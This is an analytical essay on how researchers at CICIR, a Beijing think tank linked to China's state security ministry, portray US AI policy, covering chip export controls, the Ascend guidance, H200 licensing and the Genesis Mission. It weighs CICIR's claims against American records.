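# How CICIR analysts describe US AI policy: containment and arms racing

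## What CICIR is and how much weight its writings carry

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR, 中国现代国际关系研究院) is a foreign-policy and security think tank in Beijing with ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. It mainly studies the United States, and its researchers now write regularly about US policy on artificial intelligence. They describe that policy as a race for dominance and as containment (遏制, or 遏压, which combines the words for containing and suppressing), meaning an effort to hold back China's development itself. Apart from whether they are right about US policy, how much their writing reveals about thinking in Beijing depends on what kind of institution CICIR is and who each text was written for.

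### History and place in the Chinese system

CICIR is older than the ministry. In *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, Shambaugh (2002) traces its roots to Communist intelligence work at Yan'an during the war with Japan. The targets included the Dixie Mission, a group of American observers. CICIR became an institute in 1965. The other international relations institutes closed during the Cultural Revolution, but a core of CICIR's staff kept working and apparently helped the leadership prepare for the visits of Kissinger and Nixon. In 1980 it became an "open" unit, free to meet foreigners, which Shambaugh says made it easier to collect intelligence.

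CICIR has long answered to both the ministry and the party. The ministry took over its administration and budget in the early 1980s. In 1999 CICIR moved back under the party's Central Committee, but Shambaugh found that the ministry still paid most of its bills. Its main customer was the party's Foreign Affairs Leading Group, since renamed the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which coordinates foreign policy for the top leaders. A 2020 column in The Korea Times also describes CICIR as subordinate to both, and says that as a result it reputedly has its own channel to the top leaders, while most Chinese scholars compete fiercely to get a policy note past the party's General Office.

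Having a channel does not guarantee influence, and Shambaugh thought CICIR's influence had been declining since the mid-1990s, as senior analysts retired, good younger ones left and the Foreign Ministry grew stronger. Its position under Xi Jinping looks better. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, notes that CICIR houses the country's flagship research institute on Xi's "comprehensive state security concept", which treats foreign and domestic threats as one problem.

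The most detailed public description of CICIR is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US intelligence unit that worked from foreign media. CICIR then had 380 staff, 150 of them research fellows or associate fellows, in 11 institutes, eight centres and two smaller divisions. Most of the institutes covered regions, and others covered arms control, the world economy and information security. Between June 2009 and December 2010, 53 percent of the articles on foreign subjects in its main Chinese journal dealt with the United States or Sino-US relations.

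Within CICIR, the Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies, directed by Li Yan, now writes the most on AI. Li came to AI from work on internet governance. According to ISDP's *Li Yan*, a biography from a Swedish research institute where she was a visiting fellow, she joined CICIR's information security institute in 2001 and by 2014 ran its research on internet governance as a deputy director. She had degrees in international trade and geographical economics and was then working on a doctorate in information security. She also took part in cyber dialogues with American and European counterparts, so she was familiar with foreign audiences before she wrote about AI.

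### The evidence for the ministry link

CICIR's link to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) is about as well established as such ties get, but how it works day to day is much less clear. The best single piece of evidence is from January 2009, when *Liaowang*, a magazine of the official Xinhua news agency, called CICIR "subordinate" to the MSS. The Open Source Center treated this as a rare acknowledgment of the link in the Chinese press. Geng Huichang, president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993, also became Minister of State Security in 2007, but the Center found no other senior official who had worked at both.

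Other items in the profile are weaker. The Hong Kong monthly *Cheng Ming*, which the Center itself described as prone to sensationalise, identified CICIR as the ministry's "Eighth Bureau"; a rival magazine agreed that CICIR did intelligence analysis for the ministry but disputed the label. The profile's cover note says that it rests exclusively on selected media and that the Center had not coordinated it with the rest of the government. The profile was unclassified but not meant for release, and the public has it only through an unauthorised disclosure (Aftergood 2011, *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center*). Later writers often credit the Center with calling CICIR a "Soviet-style intelligence organ", and some date the profile to 2009. The phrase comes from Shambaugh (2002), who wrote that CICIR would remain such an organ as long as the ministry funded it and the Leading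 Group was its main customer. He also thought CICIR was unsure whether it wanted to be an intelligence agency or a think tank.

More recent scholarship varies in how it describes CICIR's link to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Greitens calls it "MSS-affiliated". Alex Joske, in *Spies and Lies* (2022), goes further and treats CICIR as the public face of the ministry's 11th Bureau, run by serving intelligence officers. CICIR's own account leaves out the ministry. According to the Open Source Center's summary, its website listed commissioned research, academic exchange, graduate degrees and reports to "relevant government departments". For someone reading a CICIR article about chips, the choice between "affiliate" and "bureau" matters less than it may seem, because on either account CICIR serves officials first and the public second.

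### Four kinds of text, two kinds of reader

Several different kinds of writing circulate in English as CICIR's view. An unsigned article by a CICIR "research team", such as one from May 2025 on export controls, appears under the institution's name alone and comes closest to an institutional position. In a signed essay, such as Li Yan's on AI competition, the author has a little more freedom to express personal views, and the institution is a little less committed to them.

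Papers in CICIR's journal, *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi* (Contemporary International Relations), need the most care because many of the authors work elsewhere. In the Open Source Center's sample, CICIR researchers wrote only 26 percent of the articles, and scholars from other leading universities and think tanks wrote 36 percent. A paper in the journal shows what the editors thought worth printing, but it is CICIR's analysis only if a CICIR researcher wrote it.

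The ministry also publishes in its own name, through an account it opened on 31 July 2023 on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app. Greitens describes the posts as part of a campaign to educate the public about spies. They can conflict with other official messages. While Premier Li Qiang and economic officials were telling foreign executives at a Beijing forum that China was open for business, the ministry was warning on WeChat of espionage by foreign consultancies. The ministry has also issued its own warnings about AI, which are not CICIR texts.

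Chinese readers find CICIR's work in the journal and on WeChat. Foreigners are more likely to find it on China-US Focus, an English-language site run by the Hong Kong-based China-United States Exchange Foundation. The site introduced Li Zheng, who wrote a January 2024 essay on AI risk, only as a researcher at CICIR, without mentioning the ministry. CICIR also produces work that outsiders do not see. Shambaugh mentions internal and classified channels to government readers, and *Cheng Ming* reported two restricted bulletins, one appearing every ten days and the other every three or four.

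Even a single author can write in two registers. David Ownby, a historian who translates Chinese intellectuals, told a Center for Strategic Translation panel that Yuan Peng's foreign policy essays were elegant, but that a piece on national security Yuan wrote as head of CICIR struck him as "almost incomprehensible" because it was in the language of party documents.

### Analysis, signal or propaganda

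People commonly read such texts in one of three ways. They may be public versions of the analysis CICIR gives China's leaders. They may be signals that the state wants foreigners to receive. Or they may be propaganda, meant to spread the party's line whatever CICIR's analysts privately think.

The best evidence that CICIR tells China's leaders much the same thing it tells the public is a leak. According to Reuters' *Internal Chinese report warns Beijing faces Tiananmen-like global backlash over virus* (2020), the Ministry of State Security gave Xi and other leaders an internal CICIR paper in April 2020. It reportedly concluded that Washington saw China's rise as a threat to its economy and security and wanted to undermine public confidence in the Communist Party, and that Beijing should prepare for armed confrontation as a worst case. If this account is accurate, CICIR's public talk of containment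 is hard to dismiss as a show for outsiders. But Reuters had not seen the paper, relied on anonymous sources, and could not establish whether the leaders agreed with it. Such papers can also be leaked deliberately to send a message.

Shambaugh gives grounds for all three readings. He reports that think-tank staff sometimes carry messages to foreigners that officials cannot deliver themselves, and that analysis often had to justify policy already made. Still, he warned against dismissing the institutes as "purveyors of propaganda", citing China's 2000 defence white paper. Its harsh criticism of the United States surprised many observers, though think-tank journals had been printing the same points for a year. The journals are therefore useful for forecasting, but this example does not show whether the analysts persuaded the officials or had learned of the new line early.

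On 13 May 2026, the day President Trump landed in Beijing, CICIR published a long report on US-China coexistence. Garcia (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, compared the Chinese and English versions. The English version describes struggle as "a tool for cooperation and stability", while the Chinese version reads "seeking cooperation through struggle, seeking stability through struggle", a Maoist formula in which cooperation comes only through pressure. The report's central term, "strategic stalemate", is Mao's name for the second phase of a protracted war, after which the weaker side goes on the offensive. Garcia, who teaches at the US Army War College, concludes that the Chinese text is a real assessment for the party's foreign policy leadership and that the English version blurs it.

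Comparing the Chinese and English versions is the right kind of evidence, since a text that is changed for different readers is at least partly written for effect. But Garcia's inference holds only if CICIR produced the English version itself. Garcia says that the institute published in both languages, while Shi Jiangtao, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, describes a paper published in Chinese and points subscribers to an English translation. If a third party made the translation, the softer wording is little evidence of CICIR's intentions. Garcia also notes that the Foreign Ministry has not adopted "strategic stalemate", and reads this as a sign that the phrase comes from the security apparatus. It is equally possible that nobody higher up wanted the phrase. The report's other key term, "constructive strategic stability", is very close to the "strategic stability" that Xi announced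 at the summit. The report seems to combine an analyst's diagnosis with the leadership's slogan, and its timing is very unlikely to have been accidental.

So the three readings are not exclusive, and some features of a passage help to show which of them it supports. An admission that hurts China's case, such as that a US measure is working or that Chinese chips lag, suggests analysis, since a propagandist has little reason to make it. Publication in English on the eve of a negotiation suggests signalling. Set phrases that also appear in party newspapers that month, with no new facts, suggest propaganda. Nadège Rolland, who studies Chinese strategic writing at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told the same panel that she reads 50 to 100 papers on a theme before concluding where the debate is heading. By that standard, any claim about CICIR and AI that rests on two or three translated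 articles is provisional.

### Who translates CICIR

Few people who cite CICIR in English have read it in Chinese, so most rely on what a handful of translators choose to publish. Bill Bishop's newsletter, Sinocism, hosts a bilingual text of CICIR's May 2026 report, *The Great Changes in the World*, whose English title Garcia gives as *The Evolving World*. Sinocism also carries a monthly digest of Chinese policy debate. The May issue, *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (Sinification, 2026), places an article by CICIR vice-president Zhang Jian in the "more triumphalist strand" of opinion. The label may well be fair, but it is the digest's, not Zhang's. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translate Chinese writing on AI more broadly.

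The largest curated archive of general policy texts is probably *Interpret: China*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington started in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. Under its published criteria, editors weigh an author's affiliations, how widely others cite the text, whether it gives the official line or a new argument, and whether it seems to CSIS to be meant to "signal" a position. These criteria are sensible, but they favour texts that look authoritative or striking over the unremarkable middle of the debate. Jude Blanchette, then the project's co-director, told the Center for Strategic Translation's panel that choosing what to translate is "very subjective" and that people sometimes dig up a single document to support a story they already hold.

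*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* supports this. It compares 335 of the archive's translations with their originals and finds them largely faithful. The slant comes from selection and framing, which repeatedly present China in terms of security competition and economic development.

The CSIS archive has a gap in its coverage of CICIR's writing on AI. Its *Original Source* page for CICIR's journal lists seven texts, on subjects such as Latin America, Ukraine and Taiwan. None is about AI, and outside scholars wrote three of the seven. In September 2025 the only CICIR item on the archive's *Translation Tag* page for AI was an article about the war in Ukraine. English readers who relied on this archive would not know that CICIR had a view of American AI policy, and those who relied on China-US Focus would know only the version that CICIR's authors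 wrote for foreigners.

### Chips and export controls

Much of what CICIR writes about US AI policy concerns chips. Training a large AI model means multiplying and adding enormous tables of numbers for weeks or months. An ordinary processor handles a few of these sums at a time, whereas an AI chip does thousands at once and keeps the data in very fast memory beside the circuits. Developers wire tens of thousands of these chips together to train a model and need more to run it for customers, so a country with fewer or slower chips needs more time, money and electricity to get the same result. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Because so few companies can supply the chips, governments can restrict access to them through export controls, which forbid the sale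 of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, which can also cover products made in other countries with American technology. Since October 2022, the US government has used them to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making its own.

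## Export controls as containment

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's worldwide rule on AI chip exports. Within two days, CICIR published an analysis online, *The U.S. Enters the "Trump 2.0 Era" of AI Containment Against China* (2025), by a research team from the Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies, which Li Yan directs. The team argued that Washington had moved to a new form of containment and that its controls on China would only get tighter. Readers can now check that forecast against a year and a half of American decisions.

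### Why the AI Diffusion Rule fell

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. According to CSET, 18 close allies could buy AI chips freely, most countries could buy limited quantities, and China, Russia and similar countries could buy none. BIS wrote that it wanted to regulate the global spread of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. Earlier rules already kept the best chips from China, so the new limits fell mainly on the countries in the middle tier, where Chinese companies might buy chips through intermediaries or rent them.

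In the CICIR team's fairly sober account of the repeal, the administration and the big technology companies, led by Nvidia, accepted that the rule could help keep AI technology from reaching China. But they thought it would burden American firms with paperwork, damage cooperation with allies and push some countries to side with China. The team used months of Reuters and Bloomberg coverage to trace how the administration moved from amending the rule to scrapping it.

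Most of this matches the American record. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS complained of burdens on companies and harm to relations with dozens of second-tier countries. CSET adds that Nvidia and Oracle had strongly opposed the rule, and that on the day of the announcement Bloomberg reported talks on large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The press release does not mention a fear of losing countries to China. But Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*, also thought the appeal outside the West of free Chinese models such as DeepSeek's partly explained the change.

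The team overstated the change when it wrote that BIS had "formally" repealed the rule. BIS had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and promised to publish a regulation completing the repeal and, later, a replacement. CSET notes that earlier Biden-era rules still controlled chip exports to more than 40 countries. The only new material that day was three guidance documents, which the CICIR team read as a stopgap to prevent confusion among companies and as a "weathervane" for the replacement rule.

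### 开源 and 截流

The team sums up American strategy as 开源 (*kaiyuan*) and 截流 (*jieliu*), which Sinocism translates as "open source" and "diversion". "Open source" can mislead because 开源 is the usual Chinese term for open-source software, but here it has its literal meaning of opening up a source. The team uses it to mean that Washington spreads American technology as widely as possible so that American AI can grow. 截流 means cutting off a flow, in this case the spread of Chinese AI and of China's influence over AI abroad. "Diversion" can also mislead because in American export-control language it means illegally rerouting chips to a forbidden buyer, which is the subject of one of the three BIS documents.

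The pair is also a pun on 开源节流, an idiom familiar from household budgets and company reports that means finding new income and cutting spending. The team replaced 节, "to economise", with 截, "to intercept", which sounds the same. A Chinese reader would get the joke at once and probably wouldn't think of software.

The team could use this pair to explain why repealing a restriction might still be hostile. If the aim is a "de-Sinicized" AI ecosystem worldwide, as the team wrote, a rule capping how many American chips most countries could buy was an obstacle, while selling to the Gulf and warning companies off Huawei would help. This claim is more interesting than the usual complaint about chip bans, and it has held up better than the forecast.

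### What BIS said about Ascend chips

The team's first example of a "hardline measure" concerns Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The team quotes BIS as saying that any use of Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls. BIS did say almost exactly that in its first press release, but later softened the wording. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a note the law firm Akin Gump updated on 16 May, mentions the new version. The release now refers to "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits). CICIR's article was online by 15 May, so the team was probably quoting the original wording and not exaggerating.

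The legal document behind the press release, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), falls between the two versions. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item covered by US export rules if they know that someone has broken those rules in connection with it. BIS argues that the rules very likely cover an advanced Chinese chip, because its designers used American software or its factory used equipment that depends on American technology. If so, someone probably needed a US licence to send the design to the factory, and again to send the finished chips back. The involvement of certain blacklisted companies would also require one. Without those licences, making the chip was probably a violation, and anyone who then uses it risks fines, loss of export privileges or prison.

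BIS applies this presumption to three named chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A company can ask its supplier to confirm that the licences exist, and BIS exempts anyone who obtains a chip only to test it. The guidance therefore creates a presumption, whereas the first press release described a flat ban. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to companies everywhere that a violation is likely. This notice matters because the prohibition depends on knowledge, and a company that has read the guidance can hardly plead ignorance. For a data centre in Malaysia, for example, a presumption that only Huawei's paperwork could rebut differs little from a ban. The wording CICIR quoted was therefore close to the guidance's practical effect, although it was legally wrong.

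BIS's press release also went further than its legal text on Chinese AI models. The release warns of consequences for letting American chips train or run these models, without mentioning what the models are for. Under the narrower *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), a chip seller or cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a model it helps a Chinese party to train will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. However, BIS adds that it may blacklist foreign companies, even if they have broken no rule, for training models that "could support" such uses, a description that fits almost any capable model.

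The remaining document lists warning signs of smuggling. Several are about suspicious behaviour, such as a buyer with a residential address or a data centre without enough electricity to run the chips it has ordered. But one is simply that a cloud company cannot confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. The CICIR team was plainly right to write that the guidance had a high "China content" (含华量, a play on the phrase for gold content).

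### Military use or China's development

American officials do not deny that the controls are aimed at China, and they say the danger is military. In *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS says China uses advanced chips to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It says it extended the controls to other countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries and foreign data centres.

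German broadcaster DW's *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器* (2026) found that Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology had recently obtained servers containing Nvidia's A100, a chip the United States has barred from China since 2022. Both universities do defence research. The report shows that restricted chips reach the kind of buyer BIS worries about, but it does not establish that the servers are used for military work.

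The CICIR team replied that the stated purpose was nominal and that the real aim was to contain China (遏华). Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025) explain the reasoning behind this view in *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略*, a Fudan University paper on the "warfare" turn in American technology policy. They accept that American export controls began as a way to protect military advantage and stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But they point out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes national security depend on American leadership in technology. Under that definition, any country that might catch up becomes a security problem, whether or not its army is involved.

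BIS's own documents lend this some support, because they use language that a purely military policy would not need. The May 2025 press release ends with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance". A BIS rule of January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, refers to the need for "technological superiority" and aims to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

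Still, wanting to stay ahead of a country is different from wanting to stop its development. Even an official concerned only with weapons would struggle to separate civilian from military chips, because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and American inspectors rarely see how it is used. Using a buyer's nationality as a stand-in for military risk is crude, but it does not prove an ulterior motive. A better test of motive is what Washington did when it could sell chips to China at a profit.

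### The forecast that controls would only tighten

The team wrote that under Trump's second administration controls on China would "only tighten, never loosen". This was a reasonable extrapolation at the time, because a month earlier the administration had barred sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened specifically to comply with earlier rules. But by July 2025, about two months after the forecast, the administration had quietly let H20 sales go ahead, as Chen (陳) reported for the Taiwanese site Anue, and American officials confirmed that the new national AI plan did not treat the chip as a security threat.

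A larger reversal followed with the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS began approving licences for China in December 2025, and in January 2026 it changed its written policy for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the new policy, a maker's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen remote users, and military users remain excluded.

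American officials then pushed to speed up chip sales to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records of licences that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026 for Nvidia and AMD chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026) adds that other agencies sometimes objected.

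Few of these chips reached China at first. The House records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Chinese policy was partly responsible. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes how the government used energy subsidies to steer data centres away from chips like the H20 and towards domestic ones. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, China let H200s in that August one licence at a time, and buyers had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland.

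Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in one quarter before it stopped shipping them, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* on 18 November. Nvidia left Chinese data centres out of its sales forecast for the next quarter. The American approval was still in place, so the small number of chips reaching China in late 2026 is poor evidence that Washington had tightened its controls.

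A defender of CICIR's view could say that selling second-best chips is itself a form of containment. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) makes roughly this argument in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift*, suggesting that a complete cut-off would speed up China's own chip industry, while limited sales of slower chips could keep China a follower for longer and at lower cost. Some American officials and chip executives think this way.

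But if both refusing to sell chips and selling them count as containment, almost nothing could count against the charge. Anyone making this argument also has to explain why American critics such as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attacked the new policy for possibly narrowing America's lead. A simpler explanation for the policy is that Nvidia wanted the revenue and had influence with the president. The CICIR team had already credited Nvidia with helping to bring down the Diffusion Rule, but it does not seem to have considered that the company might also get controls on China loosened.

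### American AI for everyone else

The 开源 half of the article held up much better. In July 2025 Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, and in March 2026 the Commerce Department invited industry groups to submit proposals under the American AI Exports Program. According to the Fudan centre, a group can offer a standing package covering every layer of the technology or form around a single deal. Such exports can also shut out a Chinese rival, as in the Gulf agreements. The Commerce Department let two Gulf companies, one Saudi and one Emirati, buy as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the Emirates accepted security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment.

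In early March 2026, the press reported that BIS was drafting a worldwide licensing system, based on purchase size, to replace the Diffusion Rule. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had an easier licensing process. For purchases of more than 200,000, the buyer would have had to invest in American AI, and its government would have had to give security guarantees. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position. The CICIR team had expected the May 2025 guidance to set the tone for a stricter rule, but the administration withdrew this attempt at one on 13 March.

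The 截流 half was partly borne out. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so on paper a Chinese firm's data centre in Singapore faced stricter treatment than one in Shanghai. That fits a policy of limiting the global spread of Chinese AI, but also a worry about smuggling. It is less clear how strictly BIS applied the presumption, given that by August Chinese buyers were expected to keep most of their licensed chips abroad.

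### Who else calls it containment

Chinese officials made similar accusations. In the week after CICIR's article, Foreign Minister Wang Yi accused the United States of seeking "a complete blockade on China's chips", and on 21 May the Commerce Ministry said that Washington was abusing export controls to "contain and suppress" China. Bishop's newsletter includes both statements. The ministry also warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A company outside China that was considering Ascend chips could now get into trouble with either government.

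The ministry's case has since become harder to make because China is preparing similar controls. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to China's export-control list, including 14 whose export would be banned outright. Rong (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* that the restrictions would cover models above certain thresholds, including any trained with at least 10^26 operations, but would exempt technology that developers have already published. The Commerce Ministry defends the draft as normal practice for managing risk, much as BIS defends its own rules. China can still object that the Ascend guidance covers Chinese chips in third countries, where the United States has a weaker claim to set the rules.

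Chinese academics use much the same vocabulary as CICIR. Cai and Wang, who published before the May announcement, also write of 遏压. They borrow four strategies from Western writing on war: attrition, punishment, denial and risk. Export controls are their example of denial, which in war means weakening an enemy's ability to fight. They class closing markets to Huawei as punishment, limits on investment and student visas as attrition, and technology alliances as risk, because alliances raise the chance that China will end up isolated. The scheme is tidy but relies heavily on the war metaphor, which turns ordinary industrial subsidies into wartime defence. Cai and Wang also draw on CICIR, citing a paper on American policy by Li Zheng in its journal.

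By August 2026 Cai was giving a more detailed account. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, Cai said that Trump's first administration had targeted particular companies, Biden's had targeted the whole process of building advanced AI, and Trump's second was competing for the world market. Cai added that repealing Biden's AI orders was "in no sense" a relaxation. This is close to the CICIR team's 开源. But Cai also said that the Commerce Department weighs lost sales against security and that Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite things. These competing interests make the H200 decision much easier to understand than a single policy of containment does.

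Others see more room for agreement. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, a paper from Tongji University in Shanghai, describe American sanctions as increasingly systematic but see considerable scope for cooperation on AI safety, standards and the spread of autonomous weapons. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Fudan centre's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also described a more pragmatic approach to AI between the two countries. Officials and professors were already using the language of containment in 2025, so its use in a CICIR article is weak evidence of what the Ministry of State Security in particular believes. The forecast and the 开源–截流 pair are more useful evidence of how CICIR's analysts think.

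## The race for AI leadership

CICIR analysts see the dispute over chips as part of a larger contest over which country will lead in AI. In January 2024, two months after Xi and Biden agreed in San Francisco to pursue government talks on AI, Li Zheng wrote in *Navigating the Complex World of AI* that this contest is hard to leave because nobody can ignore the technology's potential benefits and "no one can afford to fall behind" (Li, 2024).

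Li Zheng assessed the problem over three periods. In the near term, Li argued, governments cannot measure AI's risks or benefits well, but the benefits look enormous, so they put the risks second and resist rules as binding as those on climate change or cybercrime. Other countries will not press Washington and Beijing very hard to cooperate. Over the medium term, open-source development spreads AI through networks of engineers in many countries, whom neither governments nor companies fully control. In the long run, a dangerous breakthrough could arrive before any regulator expects it. Li concluded that the most important risks do not come from international competition and that export controls "simply cannot eliminate strategic risks".

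A race of this kind does not need an aggressor, because if every government fears falling behind, even those with no wish to dominate anyone will push ahead. Li Zheng accepted that China would compete too, but objected that Washington's "suppressive" sanctions threatened other countries' legitimate right to develop AI. CICIR analysts can therefore accuse the United States of racing and still want China to compete, provided that they object only to attempts to hold a rival back. But much of what Washington does to stay ahead, such as paying for research or speeding up data centres, does not hold other countries back.

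American officials say openly that the United States is in an AI race with China. In clips included in Brookings' June 2026 discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the United States wants to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". According to Fudan University's account of Trump's Beijing visit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said afterwards that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Because officials already say this publicly, the CICIR analysts' essays are more useful on why Washington is racing and whether it can win.

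### A long race

In June 2025, less than three weeks after the CICIR team's article on export controls, Li Yan and Fan Xiaoying, a research fellow at Li's institute, published an essay for foreign readers. According to China-US Focus's summary, they argue that the competition comes down to "development ability", that America's advantages are no longer secure, and that what matters is who can lead sustainably. The same institute was warning of ever tighter American containment while saying that the American lead was slipping. These claims are reasonably consistent, since a country that is losing its lead has more reason to obstruct the one behind it.

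Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, gave a House committee a similar picture in April 2026. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building artificial general intelligence, but Chan testified that China's policymakers and its industry as a whole are running several races at once. They care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting AI into physical machines. Chan traced these priorities partly to the constraints Chinese companies face. He believed the United States would have the decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on computing power.

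This gives some reason for caution about the phrase "development ability". A country with fewer chips has an interest in defining the race as one that chips do not decide. The definition may still be right, because a model that few factories or hospitals use adds little to a country's strength. But it is vague enough that the analysts who use it would not have to admit they were wrong even if China fell far behind in the best models.

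### Silicon Valley's part in the race

Han Liqun, another CICIR researcher, looks for the source of American policy inside the United States. In *When Silicon Valley Embraces Politics*, which does not discuss China, Han (2025) begins with the technology industry's turn towards the Republican Party in 2024 and argues that technology and capital are moving "from merely lobbying Washington to reshaping it".

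Han argued that AI, cryptocurrencies and social media have become sources of political power as well as profit. "Computing power is power", Han wrote, and data centres and their energy use are its visible symbols. In the United States this power belongs largely to big companies and venture capitalists. Biden's Democrats tried to regulate them, while Trump's Republicans allied with them. Han thought that technology companies could eventually challenge the presidency and Congress, and saw Elon Musk's break with Trump as an early example. Musk had first worked through ordinary political channels, found that a president could not override the bureaucracy, and then started what Han called "a technology power party".

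Han also argued that American innovation's dependence on venture capital slows this process, because most investors would rather have a good return than run a government. This qualification is sensible, and it also applies to policy towards China. Investors who want returns will support a race when it brings them contracts and lighter regulation, and oppose it when it loses them customers. In the Brookings discussion, Ryan Hass made the related point that the Trump administration often uses the race with China to explain its drive for more energy and fewer limits on AI companies.

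Zhang Monan, of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, another Beijing think tank, drew a harsher conclusion about the same alliance. In the China-US Focus summary of an April 2026 essay, Zhang describes a "tech-political complex" that pushes for deregulation, closer ties with the military and technological blockades against China. That description fits Han's investors quite well, but it does not fit Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China.

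### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project

Li Yan's most developed argument about the race concerns the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. It is meant to combine federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experimental facilities in one platform, with help from technology companies. The government hopes for breakthroughs in areas such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and has compared the programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

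Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, saw the programme as a response to China. In her view, Washington had realised that it needed "AI for science" as well as chip embargoes and the growth of its largest technology companies. The state would pay for slow basic research that private companies avoid. Li thought this made sense, which is unusual in an essay about American efforts at dominance, but she objected to the comparison.

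Li argued that the Manhattan Project was a secret effort with one clear goal, to change the course of the war. The United States now faces a rival with a strong industrial base, capable researchers and a huge market, in a world where no country can monopolise technology. The competition covers everything from basic research to hardware and software, and Li called it a "protracted war", Mao's term. The bomb's builders had to solve particular problems in physics and engineering to reach a single breakthrough, whereas AI improves through repeated changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use across society. Li doubted that a central national platform could steer AI's development, because nobody can predict where the next advance will come from, and she used a Chinese proverb to compare the attempt to growing a southern fruit in the north.

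The contrast between a finished weapon and a technology that keeps changing is the strongest part of Li's argument, but she oversimplifies the history. The Manhattan Project pursued several routes to a bomb at once because its leaders did not know which would work, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. Li also wrote that technology, talent and capital now "move freely", but the same essay discusses China's restricted access to chips. She wrote that Trump's order acknowledges that American science lags behind China, although by her own account the order names no country.

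A government can also invoke the urgency and scale of the Manhattan Project without copying its organisation. Li partly accepted this when she called the label "little more than a political rallying point". Her doubts about central direction would apply equally to China's national plans for technology, which she did not discuss.

Li then set out three practical constraints on the programme. The first was policy continuity, since the Trump administration had cut federal research funding while committing heavily to AI, and a long programme would outlast the president's term. The second was energy. The programme was meant to help solve energy problems with AI, but it would first use a great deal of electricity on an ageing grid. The third was coordination, because government agencies, national laboratories, universities and companies would have to share data and intellectual property that they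 usually guard.

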